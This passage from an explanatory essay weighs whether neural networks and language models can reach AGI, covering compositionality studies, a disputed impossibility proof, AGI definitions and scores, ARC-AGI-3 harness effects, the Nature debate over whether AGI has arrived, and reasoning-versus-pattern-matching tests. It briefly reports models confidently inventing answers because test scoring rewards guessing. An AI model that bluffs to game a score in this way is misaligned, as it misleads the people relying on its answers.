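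To compare the network with people, Lake and Baroni gave 25 participants 14 examples of instructions in an invented language, with their outputs, and asked for the outputs of 10 new instructions. People got 80.7% right, and the network got 82.4%. When the correct output was longer than any in the examples, people got 72.5% right and the network got 77.8%. The network's weights stayed fixed during the test, so it was learning only from the examples it was given.

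The close match in overall scores is less impressive than it looks, because the researchers deliberately mixed typical human mistakes into the training at about the human rate. A more telling result is that the most systematic of their networks got every answer right when it gave its most probable response instead of sampling from its probable ones. When the training didn't include human mistakes, the same approach reduced the error on SCAN's "jump" test to under 1%.

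This result largely answers Fodor and Pylyshyn as far as attainability is concerned, because it shows that an ordinary network can learn systematic behaviour through training even though its design doesn't guarantee it. However, the result covers only small artificial languages, and the "jump" test only puts a new word into familiar kinds of sentence. Lake and Baroni also say that their method models adults' skill, not how adults acquire it.

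The researchers designed the episodes to demand this skill, so it is unclear whether less specialised training would produce it. *Is human compositionality meta-learned?* (Russin, McGrath and colleagues, 2024) considers whether the ability to combine familiar parts comes from a learning procedure that a network acquires during meta-learning and then runs on new examples. Training a network to predict ordinary text could encourage a similar procedure. An article may define an unfamiliar term in its first paragraph and then use it in new combinations, and a model that can work out the meaning will predict the rest of the article better. But a model can also predict much of the text from memorised phrases, so the pressure to learn systematically is weaker than in the specially designed episodes.

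### A proposed proof that learning is infeasible

Success on one small language cannot show that training will find a network with all of human cognition. Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) argue in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* that mathematics shows training will not find one in any practical amount of time.

They imagined an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who works under ideal conditions. She can draw as many examples as she likes from a distribution *D*, which pairs situations with the ways humans might behave in them. Her data contain no errors, and she can use any learning method that exists or that anyone might ever invent. She has to find a program *A*, within a stated limit on length, that satisfies

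Pr[*A*(*s*) ∈ *B*ₛ] ≥ |*B*ₛ|/|*B*| + *ε*(*n*)

Here *s* is a situation drawn from *D*, *B*ₛ is the set of behaviours a human might show in it, *B* is the set of all behaviours, and *n* measures how complex the situations are. If there are 100 possible behaviours and a human might show any of 5 of them, picking at random succeeds 5% of the time. The program only has to beat that by some margin *ε*, which may shrink as situations become more complex, but no faster than some power of 1/*n*. Dr. Ingenia's method doesn't have to find such a program every time, but its chance of doing so must not be negligible.

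Van Rooij and colleagues claim that even this modest task is intractable, meaning that the time needed grows too fast for any method to be practical. Their proof starts from a problem already known to be hard:

1. Someone provides examples that pair strings of zeros and ones with yes-or-no labels. Either some short, efficient program predicts every label, or no short program does noticeably better than tossing a coin. The problem is to tell which.
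2. Suppose that Dr. Ingenia had a fast method for her own task.
3. She could run it on these examples and check the resulting program on fresh ones. If it beat chance, a perfect program would exist, and otherwise none would.
4. So a fast method for her task would also solve the known hard problem, which most computer scientists believe no fast method can do.

They concluded that any system built in the next few decades is astronomically unlikely to be anything like a human mind.

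Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, places the flaw in step 3. Dr. Ingenia's method has to work on examples of human behaviour, but the proof applies it to any examples that a computer can generate efficiently. A method could work well on human behaviour and fail on this wider range of examples. The proof establishes only that no fast method can learn everything that an efficient program could compute, which computer scientists had accepted since the 1980s.

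Guerzhoy showed how much this matters by replacing "human-like cognition" with "image recognition" throughout the proof. The mathematics stays the same, so the proof would show that networks cannot learn to classify the photographs in ImageNet, a large collection on which they succeeded in 2012. It would also show that nothing can learn to tell dark images from bright ones. Images are learnable because they have structure, and human behaviour has structure too. A record of human chess moves, for instance, has to follow the rules of chess.

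A learning method also needs inductive biases, or built-in tendencies toward certain solutions, that suit this structure. The convolutional design, for example, has biases that suit natural images. Nobody has shown that a suitable bias for human-level cognition exists or that researchers could find it, and Guerzhoy does not claim that AGI is learnable.

One could try to repair the proof by pointing out that people can carry out algorithms, perhaps including some whose results are impossible to learn from examples. But people usually need pen and paper for a long algorithm. Including their notes in the training data makes learning easier, while omitting them may make the task unreasonable, like predicting a message encrypted with a secret key that appears nowhere in the data.

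Guerzhoy's objection seems decisive against the proof as it stands. Language models also provide some evidence that human behaviour is far from the worst case. They choose a plausible next word far more often than random selection from the vocabulary would, and the formal task requires only that they beat chance. Van Rooij and colleagues reply that such performance cannot scale up to more complex situations. No finite set of successes can refute a claim about how difficulty grows, but without a valid proof, their claim is a prediction.

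Reward training makes the theorem even less relevant to AGI. The theorem concerns a learner that has only samples of human behaviour, but R1-Zero learned to solve mathematical problems from automatic checks of its own attempts.

*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (Mohsin, Umer and colleagues, 2025) gives other proofs of permanent limits. One lists every possible model and constructs a function that differs from each one on at least one input, so every model gets that function wrong somewhere, whatever its size or training. Another shows that no model can correctly determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. These results rule out a system that never makes a mistake. But people can't answer every such question either, and a performance definition requires only scores as good as theirs.

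### What scale and reward have achieved

There is no proof either way, so the argument that ordinary methods will be enough rests mostly on trends. A language model's error in predicting text falls predictably as developers increase its size, training data and computation, and other abilities have tended to improve too. Mohsin and colleagues note that scores on the GSM8K word problems rose by 35 percentage points between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

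Predictable improvement can still require a very large amount of computation. Suppose each tenfold increase in computation removes 20% of the remaining avoidable error. After three such increases, training uses 1,000 times as much computation, but the avoidable error has fallen by only about half. The curve for prediction error also doesn't show which abilities will appear or when.

A second source of progress is training that rewards models for correct answers to problems whose answers can be checked. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that AI systems already matched human experts in some areas of mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check.

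*Understanding AI Trajectories*, by Heitmann, Hinrichsen and colleagues, describes what remained to be done as of September 2025. They reviewed the literature, interviewed experts and identified eight indicators of progress towards AI that could automate most cognitive labour. They found that much of the progress so far had come from using more computation to train and run models, but were unsure how much of the rest would require fundamentally new research.

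AISI's *Mapping the limitations of current AI systems*, a summary of the study, acknowledges that most of the experts interviewed thought scaling language models could be enough. The study is therefore a poor guide to how many experts hold that view. But when people who expect ordinary methods to succeed say that something important is missing, they are unlikely to be exaggerating the gap to argue against those methods.

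### The gaps, and whether they are closing

The method that worked for mathematics is difficult to apply to tasks whose results are hard to check. The results of a company's decision to enter a new market, for example, may take years to appear and have many causes, and aesthetic judgements are difficult to score. Ordinary training can use human ratings instead, but these are slower to collect and less trustworthy than checks run by a program. In September 2025, models could do such tasks, but less well than checkable ones. AISI suggested watching for AI wins in competitions with human judges, such as essay prizes. This gap is probably closing more slowly than most, because the main method behind recent progress works least well on these tasks.

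The evidence of improvement is strongest for long tasks in software. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, estimates the length of task a model has a 50% chance of completing, measured by the time a skilled person would need. AISI cited a doubling time of about seven months for this length, which would lead to month-long tasks by 2030. METR's more recent *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. The trend may be different for other kinds of work. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) also reports that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

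Longer tasks require greater reliability because each step is another chance to fail. If any uncorrected mistake ruins a 100-step task, a system that succeeds half the time must be leaving such a mistake at about 0.7% of steps. To succeed half the time at 1,000 steps, it would have to reduce that rate to about 0.07%. Models can now complete longer software tasks, which is indirect evidence that they are making fewer mistakes or correcting more of them.

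They also make things up with great confidence, perhaps partly because of how developers score them. If a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", a model with a 20% chance of being right does better by guessing. If a wrong answer loses a point, guessing scores 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 on average, so the model does better by saying "I don't know". This change in scoring requires no new theory of intelligence. It won't eliminate errors, but it could make a model's confidence a better guide to whether it is right, which would help a doctor decide whether to check its answer.

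Changing a network's weights usually takes many examples, as the "jump" experiments show, but a trained network can learn from a few examples in its prompt, as the later meta-learning study shows. Ordinary training is therefore closing the gap with people on tasks that resemble ones the network has seen before. However, it takes far more data than any person receives, which Chollet's definition of intelligence would count against it.

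A deployed model loses what it learned from a prompt once the prompt is gone. A new employee spends months learning how an organisation works, and some of the experts AISI consulted thought AGI would be impossible without this kind of continual learning. Developers can give a model a longer prompt or better notes, but Mohsin and colleagues argue that models can effectively use much less text than they nominally accept. Developers could instead keep updating the model's weights. AISI pointed to experimental models that adapt their own weights to new information, and said these would be an early sign of progress if they moved beyond laboratory demonstrations.

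Of all the gaps, continual learning is the one that existing methods are least clearly able to close. Training already updates weights with new examples, but it is hard to do this efficiently and continually without damaging what the network already knows. A better way of organising the updates might be enough, and that would count as ordinary engineering, but a solution could also need a new idea about how learning works.

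Real jobs take place in messy environments, with other people, unexpected obstacles and competing priorities. When Anthropic put one of its Claude models in charge of a vending machine, the business did not make a profit. Trials in which groups of AI agents tried to raise money for charity also revealed surprising weaknesses. These trials are more realistic than most tests, but there have been few of them, and they give little evidence of how fast AI agents are improving.

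Most experts in AISI's study agreed that AI's failure to produce original scientific ideas was a major shortcoming. AI-written papers tended to recycle existing ideas or pursue uninteresting hypotheses. Progress depends partly on how easily someone can recognise a good idea. A computer can check a formal proof, so reward training can favour a new proof that works over a familiar approach that fails. Judgments about which questions deserve years of work are much harder to score. AISI proposed tracking how often experiments confirm AI-generated hypotheses and whether leading journals accept AI-written papers.

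AISI concluded that there had been significant advances in every category it studied, but that all of them needed more.

### LeCun's other architecture

Yann LeCun thinks that more progress of this kind will not be enough. In a 2022 paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, he argued that an intelligent system needs a world model, which predicts what will happen and what the system's own actions would change. Before moving a full glass across a crowded table, for example, a person can anticipate which route would knock something over. LeCun proposed a system with a separate component that predicts the important features of a situation rather than every detail. The system would then compare the likely results of different actions before choosing one. Alliancy's September 2026 article *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* reports that he still calls language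 models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence.

*Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (Guerzhoy, 2026) interprets the 2022 argument as a claim about learning. A sufficiently large network could represent a world model, so the question is whether training on text would produce one. Guerzhoy found that surprisingly many arguments against language models are claims of this sort, although many of them appear to be about what such models could ever compute.

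Read this way, LeCun's argument gives a reason to expect language models to struggle with tasks that depend on facts about the world that people seldom write down. The argument becomes weaker as developers also train models on images, video and the results of actions. It does not show that language models have failed to learn world models from text. Researchers would have to establish that by testing the models or studying their internal workings.

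LeCun disagrees that language models are enough, but he doesn't dispute that neural networks could reach human-level intelligence, since his own proposed system would consist of neural networks that learn from data. If someone reached that level with his design in 2035, the forecast that AGI would come from neural networks would be right, but not the narrower forecast that it would come from larger versions of 2026's language models.

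## How much of human cognition today's systems cover

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, it said that the model probably marks the start of AGI, by the economic definition in its charter. Greg Brockman, the company's president, ended the press briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era" (Franzen, 2026). ARC Prize describes some of Astra's most impressive results in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, but says they do not show that it is AGI. Deciding who is right requires measuring how broad these systems' abilities are, and most tests measure only one or two abilities.

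### Ten abilities, ten points each

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, count a system as AGI if its thinking is at least as versatile and proficient as that of a well-educated adult. They took their list of abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed over the past century by giving people many different tests and analysing which scores rise and fall together. Most major intelligence tests now follow it. Hendrycks and colleagues adapted ten broad abilities from the theory, gave each one 10 points out of 100, and scored two OpenAI models from 2023 and 2025:

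| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typos in a passage | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve problems from arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip that satisfies several constraints | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Put a list of nonsense words in alphabetical order | 2 | 4 |
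| Long-term memory storage | Recall an address the user gave earlier in the day | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List many uses for a pencil | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Find the path through a maze | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Say which of two notes is higher | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Pick the larger of two numbers as fast as possible | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

Of the 30 points gained between the two models, 17 came from reasoning, mathematics, and reading and writing. Another 10 came from seeing and hearing, which GPT-4 could not do at all. The scores for speed and both kinds of long-term memory didn't change. Part of the retrieval score is for not inventing facts, and neither model earned any of those points. One sample question is about Napoleon's key strategy in his South African campaign, and the right answer is that he never fought there.

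If a later model earned full marks on everything except long-term memory storage, its total would be 90. That sounds close to human, but Hendrycks and colleagues warn that the model would have a form of amnesia that severely limited what it could do. They therefore recommend publishing all ten scores along with the total.

They also compare a mind to an engine, which is limited by its weakest parts. Taken literally, this would mean scoring a system by its worst ability. GPT-4 and GPT-5 would then both score zero, and the scores would not reflect two years of progress.

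The choice of abilities also affects the total. GPT-5 scored 29 of its 57 points on general knowledge, mathematics, and reading and writing. These are school subjects, and its training text covers them best. On the other seven abilities it scored 28 out of 70, or 40%. It would have scored lower on a list with fewer school subjects, and Hendrycks and colleagues accept that other weightings could be reasonable.

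The definition specifies tasks instead of a fixed set of questions, so anyone can grade a system by hand with the best tests available. This makes it harder for developers to train for the test, but two careful graders could score the same system differently. The standard is also higher than "well-educated" suggests, because a score of 100 represents mastery of everything tested, which most people with a degree presumably lack.

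Developers can partly make up for a model's poor memory with very long prompts, and for its unreliable recall by letting it search the internet. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions" and say they create an illusion of generality. This is too strict if intelligence is defined by performance, because a system that uses good notes to recall an address later in the day has done the task. Their stronger argument is that long prompts take a lot of computation and stop working when a task depends on days or weeks of experience, which is a failure of performance.

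### A profile measured against real people

Google DeepMind's framework does not give a total score. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) argue that earlier efforts covered too little of human cognition and lacked good comparisons with people. They list eight basic faculties: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. They then add problem solving and social cognition, which each combine several of the basic faculties, to bring the list to ten.

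Testers would give a system many tasks for each faculty, using private questions it could not have seen in training, and an independent party would audit the results. A representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education would do the same tasks with the same instructions and tools. The profile would then show the percentage of those people the system outperformed in each faculty. If a system were at the 95th percentile in reasoning and the 2nd in memory, the profile would show both figures.

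Burnell and colleagues illustrate the method with imaginary systems and give no scores for real ones. They found useful tests of problem solving, perception and world knowledge, but large gaps in tests of metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. So in March 2026 there was no good way to compare AI systems with people on four of the ten faculties.

The two frameworks also differ in which abilities they include. Hendrycks and colleagues leave out motor skills, while Burnell and colleagues include control of a body or robot under generation. Speed makes up a tenth of the total score in Hendrycks and colleagues' framework, but is measured separately in DeepMind's because it depends partly on hardware and network connections.

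Burnell and colleagues would test whole systems, including their built-in tools, because nobody uses the bare model. They admit that this is a little like concluding that a person has become more intelligent after being handed a calculator. Tools can also change what a test measures. If a system can search the internet during a test of historical knowledge, its score is weak evidence of how much it remembers. At a minimum, they require that people in the comparison get the same tools.

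They say their framework concerns what a system accomplishes, however it does so. But they also say that automatic pattern matching typically wouldn't count as reasoning. A tester who sees only the answers can't check how a system reached them, so the test would instead have to require solving problems on which pattern matching fails.

### The newest scores

More recent tests of particular abilities show that the best systems are far beyond most people in mathematics. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level problems whose answers a program can check, and most well-educated adults would probably solve none of them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 98%. This would add nothing on the scale of Hendrycks and colleagues, because GPT-5 already had full marks for mathematics.

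ARC-AGI-3 comes closer to testing general ability. A player enters an unfamiliar game without instructions and has to discover what the controls do, work out the goal and reach it. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public, not selected for skill at puzzles, and reports that people can solve all of the games.

The score depends on how many actions a system needs. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) gives the formula for each level that the system completes:

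score = (human actions ÷ system's actions)²

If the human baseline for a level is 10 actions, a system that takes 20 scores 25%, and one that takes 100 scores 1%. The baseline comes from people who completed the level, so it is harder to match than the performance of a typical person, who might have given up.

ARC Prize gave Astra two scores, 62.7% and 99.9%. The difference came from the harness, the software that manages a model's memory and tools during a test. In the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's reasoning between moves and compresses the record when it gets long. Astra's best run with the adapter cost about $19,000, and its best run without it cost $26,000.

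The harness can matter more than how much a model reasons. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7% in the adapter with its reasoning effort set to "none", 34 points more than at maximum effort in the Standard harness. The article also corrects a popular comparison between Astra's 99.9% and the 7.8% of an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol was tested in the Standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7%. OpenAI had noticed the effect before Astra's release. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no leading model got past the first level with the official harness, while Sol completed all six levels with OpenAI's.

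The Standard score is better for comparing models from different companies because they all play under the same conditions. ARC Prize also believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games this way. For a comparison with people, though, 99.9% seems fairer, because people remember why they made their last move and don't have to play from written notes alone.

With the adapter and maximum reasoning effort, Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected AI systems to need many more actions than people even when they succeeded. The result suggests that one of GPT-5's gaps has closed. On the scale of Hendrycks and colleagues, GPT-5 scored zero for "adaptation", which means working out an unstated rule from feedback, as in a card-sorting test where the examiner says only "right" or "wrong". ARC-AGI-3 requires a very similar skill. But adaptation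 is worth only one of the scale's 100 points, so a large advance on ARC-AGI-3 could barely change the total.

ARC Prize cautions that its games have fixed rules and definite goals, and are much simpler than the real world. Neither the games nor FrontierMath tests whether a system remembers next week what it learned today. A system could therefore get nearly perfect scores on both and still score zero for long-term memory storage, as GPT-5 did.

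Office work is closer to what most employers want. OSWorld 2.0 tests whether a system can complete tasks by operating a computer. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 72.6%, taking about 40 minutes per task, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes. This is clear progress, but we can't tell whether 72.6% is above or below the human level without the score of competent office workers given the same tasks and the same amount of time.

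Astra's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out on 17 November 2026. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) gives OpenAI's results for it on AA-AnalystAgent, a test that uses real spreadsheets and reports for tasks such as calculating how much California's Medicaid programme spent on medical transport. The model answered 62.5% of the questions correctly on all five attempts. Its average score per attempt would be 92.5% if it was wrong exactly once on each of the other questions, and 62.5% if it was wrong on them every time. An employer relying on a single answer would want to know which questions the model answers unreliably.

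The same problem affects METR's 50% time horizons for software tasks, since few employers would keep someone who failed half the time. Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of 16 hours. If the chance of failure is the same in every hour of work, its horizon is only about five hours at 80% success and about 14 minutes at 99%. The real figures depend on how failures are distributed, but a system with a long 50% horizon can still need a lot of checking.

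### The argument that AGI is already here

Seven months before Astra's release, four academics at the University of California San Diego had already concluded that AGI existed. Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment in *Nature*, answered their own question with the subtitle "The evidence is clear". Philosophers discussed the comment at length on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, which quotes several of its main passages. Chen and colleagues start from an informal definition of general intelligence, "a system that can do almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do". Their argument runs roughly as follows:

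1. General intelligence requires competence in many domains, and real depth in each.
2. It doesn't require perfection, mastery of every subject or a human way of thinking, since we don't demand the first two of any person and the third is only one way to be intelligent.
3. We judge whether other people are intelligent from what they say and do, without looking inside their heads, and we should judge machines in the same way.
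4. By that standard, the best language models do at least as well as people whom we already consider intelligent.
5. So these models have general intelligence.

For step 4, Chen and colleagues sort the evidence into three tiers, which Johnson describes in an article for their university. The lowest is about the level of Turing's test and includes basic literacy and adequate conversation. In a study from March 2025, judges took GPT-4.5 for a human 73% of the time, more often than they did the actual humans. Turing had predicted only that interrogators would be wrong at least 30% of the time. The middle tier, expert performance, includes gold medals at academic olympiads and PhD-level problems in several fields. Chen and colleagues think leading models have reached both of these tiers. The highest tier requires revolutionary scientific discoveries, which very few people ever make.

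The comment argues that several shortcomings of language models don't rule out human-level intelligence. Models make things up, but people also have false memories and assert them confidently. Models need far more data than children do, but a chess master who took ten years to reach a certain level plays just as well as one who took a single year. Models don't set their own goals or act unless prompted, but an oracle that answered every question correctly wouldn't either.

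These replies are persuasive on whether such systems deserve to be called intelligent, but much weaker on whether they can do almost all the cognitive tasks people can. Olympiad medals show that a system is very good at certain things, but to meet the definition it must also be bad at very few. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, a model with full marks in mathematics could not store new long-term memories. A great many cognitive tasks involve remembering what happened yesterday.

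In the Daily Nous discussion, David Duffy compared language models to people with Korsakoff's syndrome, a disorder that can leave patients unable to form new memories. He didn't think such deficits mean that someone lacks general intelligence. He is surely right about the patients, but most of them couldn't hold an ordinary job without a lot of help. So a person can have general intelligence without being able to do almost all cognitive tasks, although Chen and colleagues treat the two descriptions as equivalent.

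### Statistical approximation

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus argue in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, a longer version of their *Nature* reply, that Chen and colleagues mistake "increasingly sophisticated statistical approximations" of intelligence for intelligence itself. In their view, tests cover narrow skills in controlled conditions, and developers increasingly train models on the tests or on similar data. They also say that AGI originally meant flexible competence in unfamiliar environments, and that recent definitions are weaker.

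Any trained network is a statistical approximation of something, so the important question is whether the approximation holds on new problems. Quattrociocchi and colleagues doubt that it does, but they also make the broader claim that similar behaviour alone gives "no insight" into whether a system can generalise or correct its errors. They give the example of pigeons that learned to pick out photographs with people in them, and then did so with photographs they had never seen. This didn't show that the pigeons could reason flexibly, but their behaviour on other tasks would be good evidence of whether they could.

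The best evidence in the reply comes from a study in which people and language models judged the reliability of news sources. They often reached the same verdicts. When the evidence was thin or conflicting, however, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgement, while the models tended to give confident verdicts even when told that the matter was uncertain. Quattrociocchi and colleagues present this as a difference in the underlying process, but it is also a difference in performance. An editor who relied on the models' verdicts would publish more mistakes, and a test could penalise unjustified confidence without examining the model's internal workings.

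Their economic evidence is less convincing. They cite an estimate that AI will raise productivity by at most 0.66% over ten years, and a report that only a minority of firms earn meaningful returns from it. Firms can be slow to adopt a technology that works, so low returns are weak evidence about what the systems can do. They also said that current systems could not generalise reliably to new situations. Astra's performance on unfamiliar games has since weakened that claim, but only for games with fixed rules.

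Gary Marcus, one of the three, also co-wrote *A Definition of AGI*, which defines AGI entirely by performance. His two views are consistent if he thinks existing tests are too narrow to show whether a system meets the definition. The definition is harder to reconcile with the reply's complaint that AI researchers pay too little attention to underlying mechanisms.

### The same behaviour as evidence in people and machines

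Tim Maudlin, a philosopher of physics, objected to step 3 in the Daily Nous discussion. He agreed that we infer other people's intelligence from their behaviour, but said that part of our evidence is knowing that they are people, with brains like ours and no hidden help. He said he can usually tell at a glance that a piece of fruit in a grocery store was grown, but a glance would not be enough if he learned that many people had spent years making convincing imitations and that some of them might be on the shelves.

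Even without any bias against machines, we can reasonably treat a good explanation of a theorem as stronger evidence of understanding when it comes from a person. Suppose we start out 50% confident that the speaker understands the theorem, and that anyone who understands it would explain it well. If one in 1,000 unaided people who didn't understand it could still produce the explanation, hearing it should make us about 99.9% confident that the person understands. If half of all machines without understanding could produce it, because their makers trained them on millions of explanations, hearing it should make us only 67% confident. Both rates are invented for illustration.

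Maudlin is writing about intelligence in the ordinary sense, which he thinks depends on how a system works, but his point also matters to someone who cares only about performance. Human abilities tend to go together, so a few tests reveal a lot about a person. Almost anyone who can do calculus can also remember a conversation from the day before. GPT-5 got full marks for calculus but none for anything like remembering yesterday's conversation. Chen and colleagues rightly say that we credit people with general intelligence on much weaker evidence than we now have for language models. But we can infer many of a person's other abilities from that weaker evidence, whereas with machines we have to test more of them directly.

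Another participant asked Maudlin whether any performance could persuade him. He said no, because a giant lookup table could give the same answers. He added that language models prove an unintelligent system can produce generally good outputs without being larger than the visible universe. This assumes that language models are unintelligent, which is what the two sides disagree about.

### Whether motor tasks count

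Another participant, Daniel Story, argued that Chen and colleagues shift their definition of general intelligence. They define it by the tasks humans can do, but when critics object that some of those tasks involve moving a body, they reply that this demand reflects an "anthropocentric bias" and that people would consider a disembodied alien talking by radio intelligent. Story answered that the alien might well be intelligent but would lack AGI by their definition, because it would lack motor control and perhaps other core human abilities.

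Chen and colleagues could avoid the problem by stating from the start that motor tasks don't count, as Hendrycks and colleagues do. Their example of Stephen Hawking, who did physics while almost completely paralysed, supports that choice, since what we admire in him didn't depend on his limbs. Story's objection would still apply to anyone who adopted Google DeepMind's list, which includes motor control. Robots are improving at some motor tasks. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2.5 sorted parts on working Mercedes-Benz production lines with a 96% success rate. But sorting parts is a small fraction of what human hands can do, and the robot's success doesn't give a language model the same skill.

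### How much of the disagreement is about facts

Chen and colleagues agree with their critics that language models make things up, learn from far more data than children do, have no bodies and don't set their own goals. The two sides disagree mainly about whether any of this disqualifies a system, and another experiment wouldn't settle that. *Turing cycles* likewise criticizes Chen and colleagues' question more than the details of their answer.

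The two sides disagree partly about how well these systems handle problems unlike those in their training, how closely their confidence follows the evidence, and how much human help they need on long tasks. These factual questions matter a great deal to an employer, but they seem to explain less of the dispute than the definitions do. Chen and colleagues have a good case if "general intelligence" means the broad competence we would call intelligent in a person. A stricter definition requires a system to do almost all human cognitive tasks as well as a typical educated adult. Nobody has shown that any system meets that definition, and GPT-5 clearly did not.

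Testers could settle much of the factual dispute using the framework of Burnell and colleagues. They could give the newest systems and a representative sample of adults the same private tasks, then test both again a week later on tasks that depend on what they learned the first time. If a system failed most of the second set, Chen and colleagues could still call it intelligent, but they could no longer say that it does almost everything people do.

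## Behavioural tests of whether models reason or match patterns

Researchers can test the claim that a language model only matches patterns, as long as the critic says what kind of pattern. A problem has a surface (its names, numbers and wording) and a structure, which determines the steps to the answer. A model that relies on resemblance to its training data should do worse when the surface is unfamiliar, even if the structure is the same. It should also repeat the familiar answer when only the structure changes, as ChatGPT did when it said that ten kilos of steel weigh the same as one kilo of feathers. A model that works through the structure should do well in both cases.

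Equal accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar versions of the same problems would count against the claim that models only match patterns. The two versions must be equally difficult, and the unfamiliar ones must not appear in the training data. The size of any drop in accuracy also matters. Suppose a model solves 90% of the familiar versions and 60% of the unfamiliar ones, on problems where guessing would almost never succeed. The 30-point drop is evidence that the model relies partly on familiar surface features, while its 60% accuracy on the unfamiliar versions is evidence that it can do more than that.

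### Altered problems

In 2023, Zhaofeng Wu and colleagues tested GPT-4 and other models on eleven tasks, changing one of the usual assumptions in each. One task was adding two-digit numbers in base 9, which works like base 10 except that a column carries over at nine instead of ten, so 25 + 17 is 43. The researchers also asked simpler questions to check that the models understood the altered rules. GPT-4 was almost always right in base 10 and much less accurate in base 9. Across the tasks, the models often did better than they could have by reciting the usual answers, so they had learned something more general. But they had learned less than their scores on the usual versions suggested.

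*GSM-Symbolic*, a 2024 study by Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple, tested models on altered versions of GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems. The researchers turned 100 of the problems into templates and filled in new names and numbers. Scores varied from one set of versions to another, and generally fell when the numbers changed. Adding remarks that didn't affect the answer reduced accuracy by up to 65%. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's are a bit smaller than average. The correct total is 190, but some models subtracted the five smaller kiwis.

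School maths problems rarely contain irrelevant numbers, so a model trained on them may have learned to use every number it is given. That habit would cause mistakes with office reports, where most of the numbers are irrelevant to any given question.

Companies have since replaced the models in both studies, and researchers have started generating new problems for each test. *BeyondBench* (Srivastava, Hussain et al., 2025) tested 101 models on 44 kinds of task, each with more than 10¹⁵ possible problems, so a model could hardly have memorised the answers. On the hardest group of tasks, which includes Sudoku and graph colouring, Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 56.21%. Without tools such as code, GPT-5's overall accuracy fell by 16.81% and the much smaller GPT-5 nano's fell by 43.95%.

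These results are hard to explain if models only recall stored answers. They are weaker evidence that models can solve unfamiliar *kinds* of problem, because every model was trained on a lot of text about Sudoku. Astra's success on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 is better evidence of that ability.

### The Tower of Hanoi

The best-known dispute over these tests began in June 2025 with *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), an Apple paper that tested reasoning models on puzzles of increasing size. A larger puzzle has the same rules, so a model that has worked out a general method should be able to keep using it.

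In the Tower of Hanoi, a stack of disks sits on one of three pegs, with the largest at the bottom. The player has to move the stack to the third peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. To move *N* disks, the player moves the top *N* − 1 to the spare peg, moves the largest disk to the third peg, then moves the rest on top of it. Each extra disk therefore doubles the minimum number of moves and adds one, so *N* disks take at least 2ᴺ − 1 moves. Three disks take 7 moves, eight take 255 and ten take 1,023.

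The models had to list every move, and a single illegal move made the answer wrong. Shojaee and colleagues ran each model 25 times at each size. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with its reasoning mode on, was nearly perfect with five disks. The reasoning models' accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight disks and soon fell to almost zero. The reasoning models did better than ordinary models on puzzles of medium difficulty, but no better on the easiest ones, and both kinds failed on the hardest.

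The models wrote longer chains of thought as the puzzles grew, but began to write less near the size at which they started to fail, although most were well below their output limits. Shojaee and colleagues took this decline as a sign of a fundamental limit. When given a method for solving the puzzle, the models still failed at about the same sizes.

They found similar collapses in three other puzzles, including River Crossing. In that puzzle, several actors and their agents must cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too. Three pairs can cross in 11 moves, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet made an error by about the fourth move.

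### The comment and the answer to it

In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a comment that credits Claude Opus with most of the writing, Lawsen (2025) blamed the design of the experiment. His most damaging objection was that Shojaee and colleagues had included River Crossing puzzles that had no solution and marked the models wrong for failing to solve them. A boat that holds three people cannot carry six or more pairs across under these rules. Lawsen said that the models had lost points for correctly recognising that the puzzles were impossible, but a model that wrote illegal moves would also have scored zero.

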